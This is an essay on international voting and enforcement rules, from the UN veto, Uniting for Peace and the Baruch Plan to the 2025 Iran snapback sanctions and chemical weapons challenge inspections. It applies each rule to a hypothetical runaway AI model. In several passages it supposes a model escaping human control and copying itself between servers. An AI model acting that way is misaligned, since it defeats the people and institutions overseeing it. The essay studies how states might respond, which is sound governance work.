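| Uniting for Peace | General Assembly; two thirds of those voting yes or no | Recommendations, including sanctions | Five days from the veto to an Assembly resolution in 2022 |
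| Debate after a veto (resolution 76/262) | Nobody has to vote | A public debate | Within ten working days |
| Procedural vote | Security Council; nine of fifteen, with no veto | A meeting, an agenda item or a call for an emergency session of the Assembly | Can be the same day |
| Absence of a permanent member | Security Council, without the absent member's vote | Full enforcement | Two days in 1950 |

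The General Assembly adopted resolution 377A, "Uniting for Peace", in November 1950. It lets the Assembly take over if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call an emergency special session, which should open within 24 hours. If all 193 members vote yes or no, a resolution needs 129 yes votes to pass.

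The Assembly's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a good test of the route. Russia vetoed a Council draft on 25 February 2022. Two days later, eleven Council members voted to send the matter to the Assembly. Russia voted against this but could not block it, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw. Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly had no means of forcing it to.

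An Assembly resolution can still help to organise sanctions. In May 1951, during the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and atomic materials to China. It could recommend an embargo on AI chips in the same way. States are normally free to refuse to sell chips to each other without a resolution, so a resolution would mainly add a common list of embargoed goods and political pressure on countries that would rather stay out. Only the few countries that make advanced chips would need to comply for the embargo to hurt its target.

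Shutting down servers is harder because the Assembly can only recommend, so Ireland, Malaysia and Brazil could each ignore a call to disconnect the model. Under Resolution 377A, the Assembly can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A model that is dangerous but has not yet done any harm would only be a threat to the peace. Even after an attack, it is doubtful whether a recommendation could legalise force that the Charter otherwise forbids.

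Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein proposed in 2022, requires the General Assembly to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. The permanent member has to defend its vote in public or visibly decline to, but it does not have to change the vote. The debate could embarrass an American or Chinese government shielding a company if the victims were hospitals in a dozen countries. However, a runaway model could do its damage well before the ten days are up.

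Procedural votes are useful because they cannot be vetoed. In December 2014 the Council put human rights in North Korea on its agenda by eleven votes, although China and Russia voted against. Nine members could similarly force a meeting about a dangerous model and invite technical experts to present evidence. If the permanent members disagree because they have seen different evidence, the meeting could change how they vote. It would not change the vote of a member that already knows a model built by one of its companies is dangerous.

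The Council's one major escape from the veto was accidental. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. Two days later the Council, with no Soviet delegate present to veto the resolution, called on states to help repel the attack. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August, and no permanent member has made the same mistake since, so a plan for AI emergencies can hardly rely on such an absence.

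The Council could also agree in advance that a measure will take effect unless it votes to stop it, so that a veto would keep the measure in place. The Council used such a rule for the sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025.

### What the veto protects

The main argument for the veto is that it prevents war between great powers. If fourteen members could authorise a strike on a data centre in the United States or China, the strike would be no safer for having their votes, because the target would still have nuclear weapons. A government that expected to lose such votes might also leave the UN, as Germany, Japan and Italy left the League of Nations in the 1930s. The Council would then lose whatever influence it had over the country that mattered most.

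The Korean War supports this argument. In 1950, the Council authorised states to fight North Korea, a Soviet ally, while the Soviet Union was absent. Within months, American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops, and Soviet pilots secretly joined in. A Soviet veto would probably not have kept the United States out of the war, since President Truman was already sending forces. But the episode shows what can follow when a majority authorises force over a great power's objections.

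The veto also guards against acting on false alarms, which matters most for the measures that would do the most damage. The permanent members would have to carry out most of any large intervention, so a measure that all five accept is more likely to happen.

Critics of the veto reply that nuclear deterrence probably explains the absence of a world war better than voting rules do. The veto has also not stopped permanent members from fighting smaller wars. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 without a Council resolution authorising the invasion, after France threatened to veto one.

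A better objection, in the case of AI, is that the veto covers far more than its main justification requires. To avoid a war between great powers, a permanent member only needs to be able to block the use of force against itself. Article 27(3) also lets it block an asset freeze on a private company, or an order to disconnect rented servers in a third country. It can even use the veto to protect its allies, as Russia did repeatedly over Syria.

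The permanent members could easily write a narrower veto, keeping it for armed force and accepting a qualified majority for measures against companies. But an order against OpenAI or Anthropic would take valuable property from an American company and perhaps give its Chinese rivals an advantage. The American government could reasonably fear that a majority would vote for such an order on flimsy evidence. Neither of the leading AI powers would therefore consider a narrower veto without some protection against false accusations, such as independent technical findings.

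Voluntary restraint has also made little progress. In 2015 France and Mexico were promoting a proposal that permanent members not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. France and Britain, which have not cast a veto since 1989, also support a related code of conduct. China, Russia and the United States, the three permanent members that still use the veto, do not support it.

### The Baruch Plan

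The most serious attempt to remove the veto for a dangerous technology came from the United States, a permanent member of the Security Council and then the only country with atomic bombs. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. The Commission consisted of the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

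The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, prepared by an American committee, set out a plan that did not depend on a vote to punish violators. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would rest on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would spread its plants across many countries in a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. Each could then decide how to respond.

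Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal, did so in a speech on 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He called for swift and certain punishment of any state that built a bomb, seized the authority's plants or ran a dangerous project without a licence. He insisted that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy.

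Baruch argued that if a government seized one of the authority's plants, there would be too little time for an extended discussion about what to do. He estimated that another country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb. Once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one could do it in twelve months, or less with secret preparation. A runaway AI model would leave far less time than that.

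His plan would also have made false alarms rare. Only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so anyone else found running one would clearly be breaking the rules. In terms of the voting model, members would rarely mistake a harmless plant for a forbidden one. It is harder to tell whether a data centre is dangerous, because the same chips can run a dangerous model or a payroll system.

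The speech left open who would vote on punishment, by what majority, and who would carry it out. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret the plan as including the possibility of atomic attack. In 1946 only the United States could have carried one out, so the Soviet Union had reason to see the loss of its veto as permission for American strikes.

The order of the plan's steps also favoured the United States, so removing the formal veto would not have made the two sides equal. The Soviet Union would first have had to allow a survey of its resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. The United States could have collected the information and then withdrawn with little loss, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

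Delegates applauded the speech but privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out the controls. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would continue to apply. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, the plan was as one-sided as Baruch's. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet government expected anyone to accept it.

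The Soviet Union also had good reason to expect to lose votes, because most of the Council's members were friendly to the United States. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any international controlling body would probably be American in reality. Buchanan and Tullock would expect a member in this situation to insist on a veto.

On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on vetoes over punishment by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but a cable sent home that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), confirms that it took place in the commission. According to the cable, Gromyko objected that the report did not place the controls within the Security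 Council's system and in effect revised the Charter. He also wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first.

The commission took six and a half months to reach a recommendation, which had no force by itself. Its report then went to the Security Council. In June 1948, nine of the Council's eleven members voted to approve the commission's work, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, which ended the attempt to abolish the veto for atomic energy.

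### Why it failed

The veto was only part of the reason the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were several causes, any of which might have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the negotiations closely, but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Many American officials were no keener on an agreement. They valued their nuclear monopoly and expected it to last, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

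No voting rule could have solved the problem of inspection, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure the United States would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet atomic programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments. The problem may well return with AI, since inspectors who can examine a model closely enough to judge whether it is dangerous might also be able to help steal it.

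Some of Baruch's contemporaries thought removing the veto would make no practical difference. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the controls broke down, cooperation in the UN would break down too, with or without a veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that once a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They also suggest that Baruch had emphasised it so much in public that he could no longer compromise.

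The critics were probably right that the veto would have mattered little after a Soviet violation, because no UN vote would have settled whether the United States went to war over it. Their argument is weaker for a company's AI model, where most of the useful measures fall well short of war. A Council order would oblige Ireland, for example, to disconnect the company's servers even if the Irish government had no complaint against the company and feared losing its investment. Without the order, a country that wanted the servers disconnected, such as Japan, would have to persuade each host state separately. A veto can therefore matter a lot when the target is a company and the host states are undecided.

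Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from 1946. A proposal that would normally have seemed naive became the official policy of the country with the most to lose from it, because a frightening new weapon had appeared just after a terrible war. They are cautious about applying this to AI because 1946 is only one example. Private companies do most AI development, whereas states ran the early atomic programmes. Compliance is also harder to verify. The danger is harder to see as well, and many governments still doubt that a model could escape human control, whereas it was clear in 1946 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

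When control by agreement failed, some people in the United States and Britain wanted to prevent a Soviet bomb by force. Several American generals favoured this, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

The American government never attempted a strike on the Soviet Union, and the lack of Security Council approval was its least important reason. The public was tired of war, and a strike would probably have started another one in Europe. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. Planners assumed in one war plan that the American monopoly on atomic bombs would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

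## Iran's nuclear programme: a majority vote, air strikes and sanctions that no veto could stop

In 2025, other governments acted against Iran's nuclear programme in three ways, each under a different decision rule. In June, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, found by majority vote that Iran had broken its obligations. Later that month, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without a vote by any international body. In September, UN sanctions on Iran returned under a clause that restored them unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

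Iran denies wanting a bomb, but before the strikes it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, the stockpile could be enough for ten bombs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

### A majority vote in Vienna

The Board has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board designates the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, usually 13, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Every member has one vote and none has a veto. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a majority of those voting yes or no for most decisions. A tied proposal fails, and two thirds of the members must be present. Because abstentions do not count as votes, a resolution could in theory pass by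 one vote to none with 23 abstentions.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. In the Security Council, the Chinese and Russian votes would have defeated the motion. It would also have failed if the Board required votes from two thirds of its members, or 24. Iran had no seat on the Board at the time, but if it had, the rules would have let it vote in its own case.

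The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites, which the agency linked to a programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had failed since 2019 to explain the uranium traces that inspectors found, so the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material to weapons. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. A council on AI might likewise find it easier to agree that a company had refused to let inspectors examine its model than that the model was dangerous.

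The IAEA's Statute lets the Board call on a country to correct its behaviour. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment, and it must report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It cannot impose sanctions, seize uranium or force its way into a plant. If it makes no decision, inspections continue under the country's existing agreement.

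The Board can move quickly, because any member can call a meeting, normally with 72 hours' notice, and the chairman can waive the notice in exceptional circumstances. But between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate before it made its finding, and it then put off the report to the Security Council for another 15 months. Majority rule meant Russia and China could not stop the Board, but most of the other members still wanted to give Iran more chances.

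Iran responded to the finding within hours by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, 13 June. On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear sites, including the Fordow enrichment plant. Fordow lies under a mountain, and only the United States had conventional bombs heavy enough to threaten it. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

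The Israeli government and President Trump made these decisions, and their own armed forces carried them out. Israel claimed self-defence against an imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. It also argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had attacked it directly and through allied militias. The United States told the Security Council on 27 June that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning the defence of Israel. It said it aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop Iran from acquiring and using a nuclear weapon.

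It is disputed whether the right of self-defence covers a weapon that does not yet exist. The evidence that Iran was building one was disputed too. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies had assessed that it was not. Supporters of the strikes could reply that once anyone had proof of a finished bomb, it would be too late to bomb the plants. Advocates of attacking a data centre could make the same argument about a model in training, and outsiders would find it just as hard to check.

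The Security Council held emergency meetings on 13, 20 and 22 June but adopted nothing. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire, but the draft never came to a vote. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told his Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, according to a report by Grossi that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian.

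Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution authorising the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed one condemning them. In 1981, by contrast, the United States joined a unanimous Council vote condemning Israel for bombing a reactor in Iraq. A state that is able to act alone and has the support of a permanent member can act without the Council's authorisation, with little risk that the Council will condemn it afterwards.

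### How the snapback clause works

The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, most of them imposing sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit the programme in exchange for sanctions relief under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Western governments worried that if they lifted the sanctions and Iran cheated, Russia or China could veto new ones.

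Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, dealt with this by reversing the question the Council votes on. The text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure, known as snapback, has five steps.

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
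2. If no member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council must vote within 30 days of the notification. The draft needs the usual nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
5. The relief continues if the state that complained reports before the deadline that the problem is resolved.

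A state that wants sanctions therefore no longer has to win over all five permanent members. Sanctions return by default unless the Council votes to continue relief, and any one permanent member can veto that resolution.

In the voting model used earlier, the Council stops about 33% of dangerous systems under its ordinary rule. If any permanent member that suspects a danger can trigger a snapback and then vote against relief, the Council stops 99.97% of them. But it also stops 41% of harmless systems, because only one of the five permanent members has to be mistaken.

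The same resolution also reversed a default, this time in Iran's favour. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed proposed sales of nuclear goods to Iran. If it recommended approval, the sale counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. A permanent member that supported the sale could therefore veto its rejection. Reversing a default helps whichever side benefits when the Council does nothing.

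The clause left room for argument about who could use it, and even an automatic measure needs enough states to accept that it was validly triggered. In August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the deal, the United States tried to use the clause, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and almost no other government treated the sanctions as restored.

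### The use of the clause in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They could not wait much longer, because the clause was due to expire on 18 October. France's representative told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded all the deal's limits.

The three governments offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia considered the agreement serious progress. France still wanted to know where the uranium was and called this a minimal demand.

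No other member had submitted a draft to continue the sanctions relief, so South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted one. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if Britain, France and the United States had not voted against it.

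Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. The Council rejected this on 26 September by the same margin, and the sanctions returned the next day. They include an arms embargo, restrictions on ballistic missile development, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear technology (Massoud, 2025, *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran*). Iran is the main target, but the asset freezes also cover companies. Every UN member is supposed to enforce the sanctions through its own banks, ports and customs officers.

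Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September that "there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void". Russia and China maintain that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and that all the sanctions ended with it.

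One of their objections is that the Europeans skipped the deal's process for settling disputes, which allows 35 days, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. Britain replied that the clause requires only a notification from a state that believes another party is in serious breach. Resolution 2231 supports Britain on this point, since it only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures.

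Russia also argues that the Europeans lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. This objection is stronger, because a state that has not kept its side of a bargain is in a weak position to enforce the other side. China points out that Iran scaled back its compliance only after the United States had left the deal. But the clause does not require the complaining state to have complied with the deal itself, and it names no court to decide whether a notification is valid, so each government has reached its own conclusion.

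### Sanctions without a working committee

The clause restored the sanctions automatically, but the Council still had to take ordinary decisions to monitor them. The outcomes of the votes since June 2025 have depended heavily on which voting rule applied.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Adopted |
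| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 26 September 2025 | Security Council | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 20 November 2025 | IAEA Board | Urge full compliance and information on uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 | Adopted |
| March 2026 | Security Council | Hold a debate on the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Adopted |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Adopted |
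| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Extend the sanctions experts' mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The Council split 11 to 2 in both of its 2026 votes, with Russia and China against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In March this was enough to hold a meeting, which is a procedural decision, but in September it was not enough to extend the mandate of the panel of experts that monitors the sanctions.

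Russia and China have obstructed the rest of the monitoring system too. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions has not met since the Council re-established it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). Its members have not agreed on a chair. Russia and China also rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed in April, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

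Britain maintains that the veto in September did not affect the sanctions and that they still bind every UN member. Most Council members agree, but Russia and China do not recognise the arms embargo. It is much weaker as a result, because they are two of the countries best able to sell Iran weapons. Britain has accused Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of buying Iranian drones for the war in Ukraine.

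Western governments could monitor the sanctions themselves. According to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), one possibility is to copy the team that a group of states set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence of violations, though Russia and China are unlikely to accept it as impartial.

### Whether the strikes and sanctions worked

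The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to see what remained. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety and has not been able to verify the stockpile of 60% enriched uranium since. In November 2025, after the Board passed another critical resolution, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on resuming inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

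The strikes did not end the military conflict either. A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit Iran's nuclear facilities again. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but renewed fighting soon undermined it. The United States was still striking Iranian territory in November.

In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the first war. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about shortly before that war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. This is apparently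 the plant that Iran announced in response to the Board's finding.

None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb, or that it would be further from one if nobody had attacked. Iran had been obstructing inspectors for years before the strikes, and it would probably have much more enrichment capacity today without them. But although the attacks left a smaller programme, inspectors mostly cannot see it, whereas they could see part of it before. Iran refuses inspections for as long as the United States threatens it. In a note that the Iranian news agency Mehr published in September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna also argued that the country's inspection agreement has no provisions for wartime.

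A strike on a data centre might similarly destroy the chips but miss copies of the model, which the host state would then have a strong reason to hide.

The effect of the restored UN sanctions is even harder to judge. They have not brought the inspectors back, and their economic effect is hard to separate from that of the United States' own sanctions, which were already extensive and have grown during the war. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued in November 2026 that the economic pain on Iran was great enough to make further military action unnecessary. Even if he is right, much of that pain comes from American measures that did not need a UN vote.

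### What an AI version would need

Snapback was possible only because the governments it would later bind had already agreed to it. Russia and China voted for the clause in 2015, and Iran accepted the deal because it wanted relief from the sanctions. If Britain and France had first proposed the clause in August 2025, Russia or China could have vetoed it. A similar clause for AI would have to be in place before anyone knew whose model had escaped.

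Resolution 2231 says explicitly that the deal sets no precedent for any other state, but treaty drafters could still copy the method. They would first need some sanctions to suspend. The Iranian clause brought back measures that all five permanent members had already accepted, and no comparable UN measures exist for AI. States could agree on a list of sanctions, such as bans on selling advanced chips to an operator or renting servers to it, and suspend them for countries that accept inspections. If Japan complained about the Canadian company's model, the company would lose access to advanced chips and foreign servers after a fixed period unless the Council voted to keep the sanctions suspended.

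In principle the clause would work even against an American or Chinese company. If Japan complained about a Californian model, the United States could vote to continue the sanctions relief, but China could veto the resolution and the sanctions would take effect. Neither country is likely to accept the clause as it stands, because each would be giving up a veto that protects its own most valuable companies, whereas the veto that Russia and China gave up in 2015 protected Iran. Both would also want protection against false accusations.

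An AI treaty could combine the two procedures used against Iran. The IAEA Board could establish facts by majority vote but had no power to enforce anything, while the snapback clause allowed sanctions to be enforced on the basis of one government's belief. Under a combined procedure, the countdown to sanctions would begin only after a technical board had found a serious violation by majority vote. In the five-member model, requiring three votes instead of one removes nearly all the false alarms and misses few extra dangers. The board's finding would also make it harder to dispute whether the clause had been validly triggered.

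The treaty would also have to settle the practical arrangements for enforcement in advance. If inspectors, their budget and the chair of the sanctions committee need fresh approval, a government that loses the main vote can still obstruct enforcement, as Russia and China have done. An expiry date is also a problem, because the accused state can try to hold out until the clause lapses, and its accusers have to act before then even if talks are making progress.

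Thirty days is also far too long for a model that is copying itself between servers. Resolution 2231 allowed five working days for rejecting nuclear sales, which shows that the Council can accept a shorter deadline. A treaty could suspend a company's access to foreign servers at once, with the Council voting later on whether to restore it. If the alarm proved false, the company would lose some business but could regain access.

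## Chemical weapons inspections that go ahead unless three quarters of the council object

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Like the snapback clause for Iran, it contains a measure that takes effect unless a council votes to stop it. Any of the 193 parties can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, including a private or undeclared one, though none has ever done so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends the inspectors. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41 states on the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to block it.

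### From the demand to the inspection

Suppose Japan suspects a factory in Brazil of making nerve agent. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the rules for demanding an inspection, and *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same site, gives the timetable.

1. Japan sends its request to the council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must identify the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.
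2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, prepares a team and gives Brazil at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival.
3. The council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. This takes 31 votes out of 41, and neither Japan nor Brazil may vote. The team does not wait for the council to finish its discussion.
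4. If Brazil disputes the boundary of the site, it must propose another within 24 hours of the team's arrival, and take the team there within 36. Negotiations can then continue for up to 72 hours, after which Brazil's boundary applies.
5. Whatever the boundary, Brazil must give access within the area that Japan named no later than 108 hours after the team's arrival.

The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if Brazil agrees, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). The whole process can therefore take about eight and a half days from the notice to Brazil, and small practical problems could make it longer. In the fictional scenario from Tucker's workshop, the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines serving the country had only ten free seats each per flight.

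Brazil cannot refuse the inspection, but it can limit what the team sees. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

Brazil would have up to five days to clean the factory between the notice and the team's entry. Asada (2006), in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites experts who think this is tolerable because modern equipment can find traces of chemical agents even after extensive cleaning. An AI developer could copy a model elsewhere and delete the original in far less time. The right to log off computers would also defeat an inspection meant to examine their contents. The AI treaty drafts that borrow from this procedure need much shorter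 deadlines and different rules on access.

### What happens when members are undecided

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has the opposite default. Any party may request an inspection to find out whether a nuclear explosion has taken place (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). But the inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours. A late draft required a simple majority, but negotiators raised the threshold to satisfy China.

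Both thresholds count all members, so a member that is absent or abstains helps an inspection go ahead under the chemical weapons rule and helps prevent one under the test ban rule. If 11 members of the chemical weapons council don't vote, the other 30 cannot block an inspection even if they all want to. The test ban council cannot start an inspection if 22 members don't vote, even if the other 29 are in favour. Neither Japan nor Brazil may vote, so if both sat on the chemical weapons council they would count towards the 11, and Japan would need only nine other governments not to vote.

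In the voting model used earlier, where members recognise 80% of real violations and wrongly suspect 10% of innocent sites, both rules work well if all members vote according to their own judgement. The chemical weapons council blocks 99.8% of inspections of innocent sites, and the test ban council approves more than 99.9% of inspections of real violations.

Now suppose that governments dislike taking sides, so members who would vote to change the default abstain half the time. The chemical weapons council then blocks fewer than one in 10,000 inspections of innocent sites, and the test ban council approves only one in 200 justified inspections. Nearly every case ends in the default outcome, even though the members' judgement is as good as before.

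The chemical weapons rule seems better for inspections, because a needless inspection causes the inspected state some disruption and may expose a few secrets, whereas failing to carry out a needed one could leave a weapons programme running. The same rule would be much harder to defend for an order to shut down a model that hospitals rely on.

The test ban's stricter rule does less harm than the figures suggest because its members would have better evidence. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect all but the smallest nuclear tests, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). A government may also base an inspection request on data from its own satellites and sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* records that some negotiators opposed this because countries with more of this equipment could use it selectively,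 but the United States insisted on it. No network can detect a hidden chemical plant from the other side of the world, and a hidden AI model would be at least as hard to find.

### Why nobody has demanded an inspection

One explanation is that nobody needs to demand an inspection, because governments that know inspectors can turn up anywhere at 12 hours' notice decide against making chemical weapons. This may be true of some governments, but others have accused each other of violations without demanding an inspection. In 2003 the United States told a conference of the parties that it believed Iran had stockpiled several kinds of chemical agent, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay. Britain has argued that inspections must happen reasonably often to deter anyone, and Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials feared the unused right would lose its credibility.

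Fear of retaliation is a better explanation. The convention sets no limit on how many inspections a state can demand, so Iran could have answered an American demand with one of its own. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but Asada points out that doing so would break the convention.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden 2020) proposes that several countries make a demand together, so that no single one attracts the retaliation. Greengarden also expects the council to block a retaliatory demand as frivolous. But blocking it would take the same 31 votes that Greengarden thinks almost impossible to gather against an American demand. In July 2020, 12 of the council's members declined to support a decision against Syria. If the same 12 had declined to block a Syrian demand, it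 would have gone ahead.

Governments may also doubt that an inspection would find anything. A request must include information that could reveal an intelligence source, and the inspectors might still miss the evidence. The public could then conclude that the accused state was innocent. Asada suggests that the United States might prefer to leave a state under suspicion, because an inspection that found nothing would make it harder to justify acting alone.

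OPCW inspectors visited Syria's Barzah research centre, near Damascus, twice in 2017 and found no sign of a violation. These were not challenge inspections, and the Syrian government had more than five weeks to prepare for the first. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 76 missiles at Barzah and attacked two other sites.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. They evidently knew which buildings they suspected, and an inspection would have taken little longer than preparing the strikes did. But chlorine has many ordinary uses, so finding some at a pharmaceutical laboratory would have proved little. The governments also wanted to show that using chemical weapons had consequences, which an inspection alone could not do.

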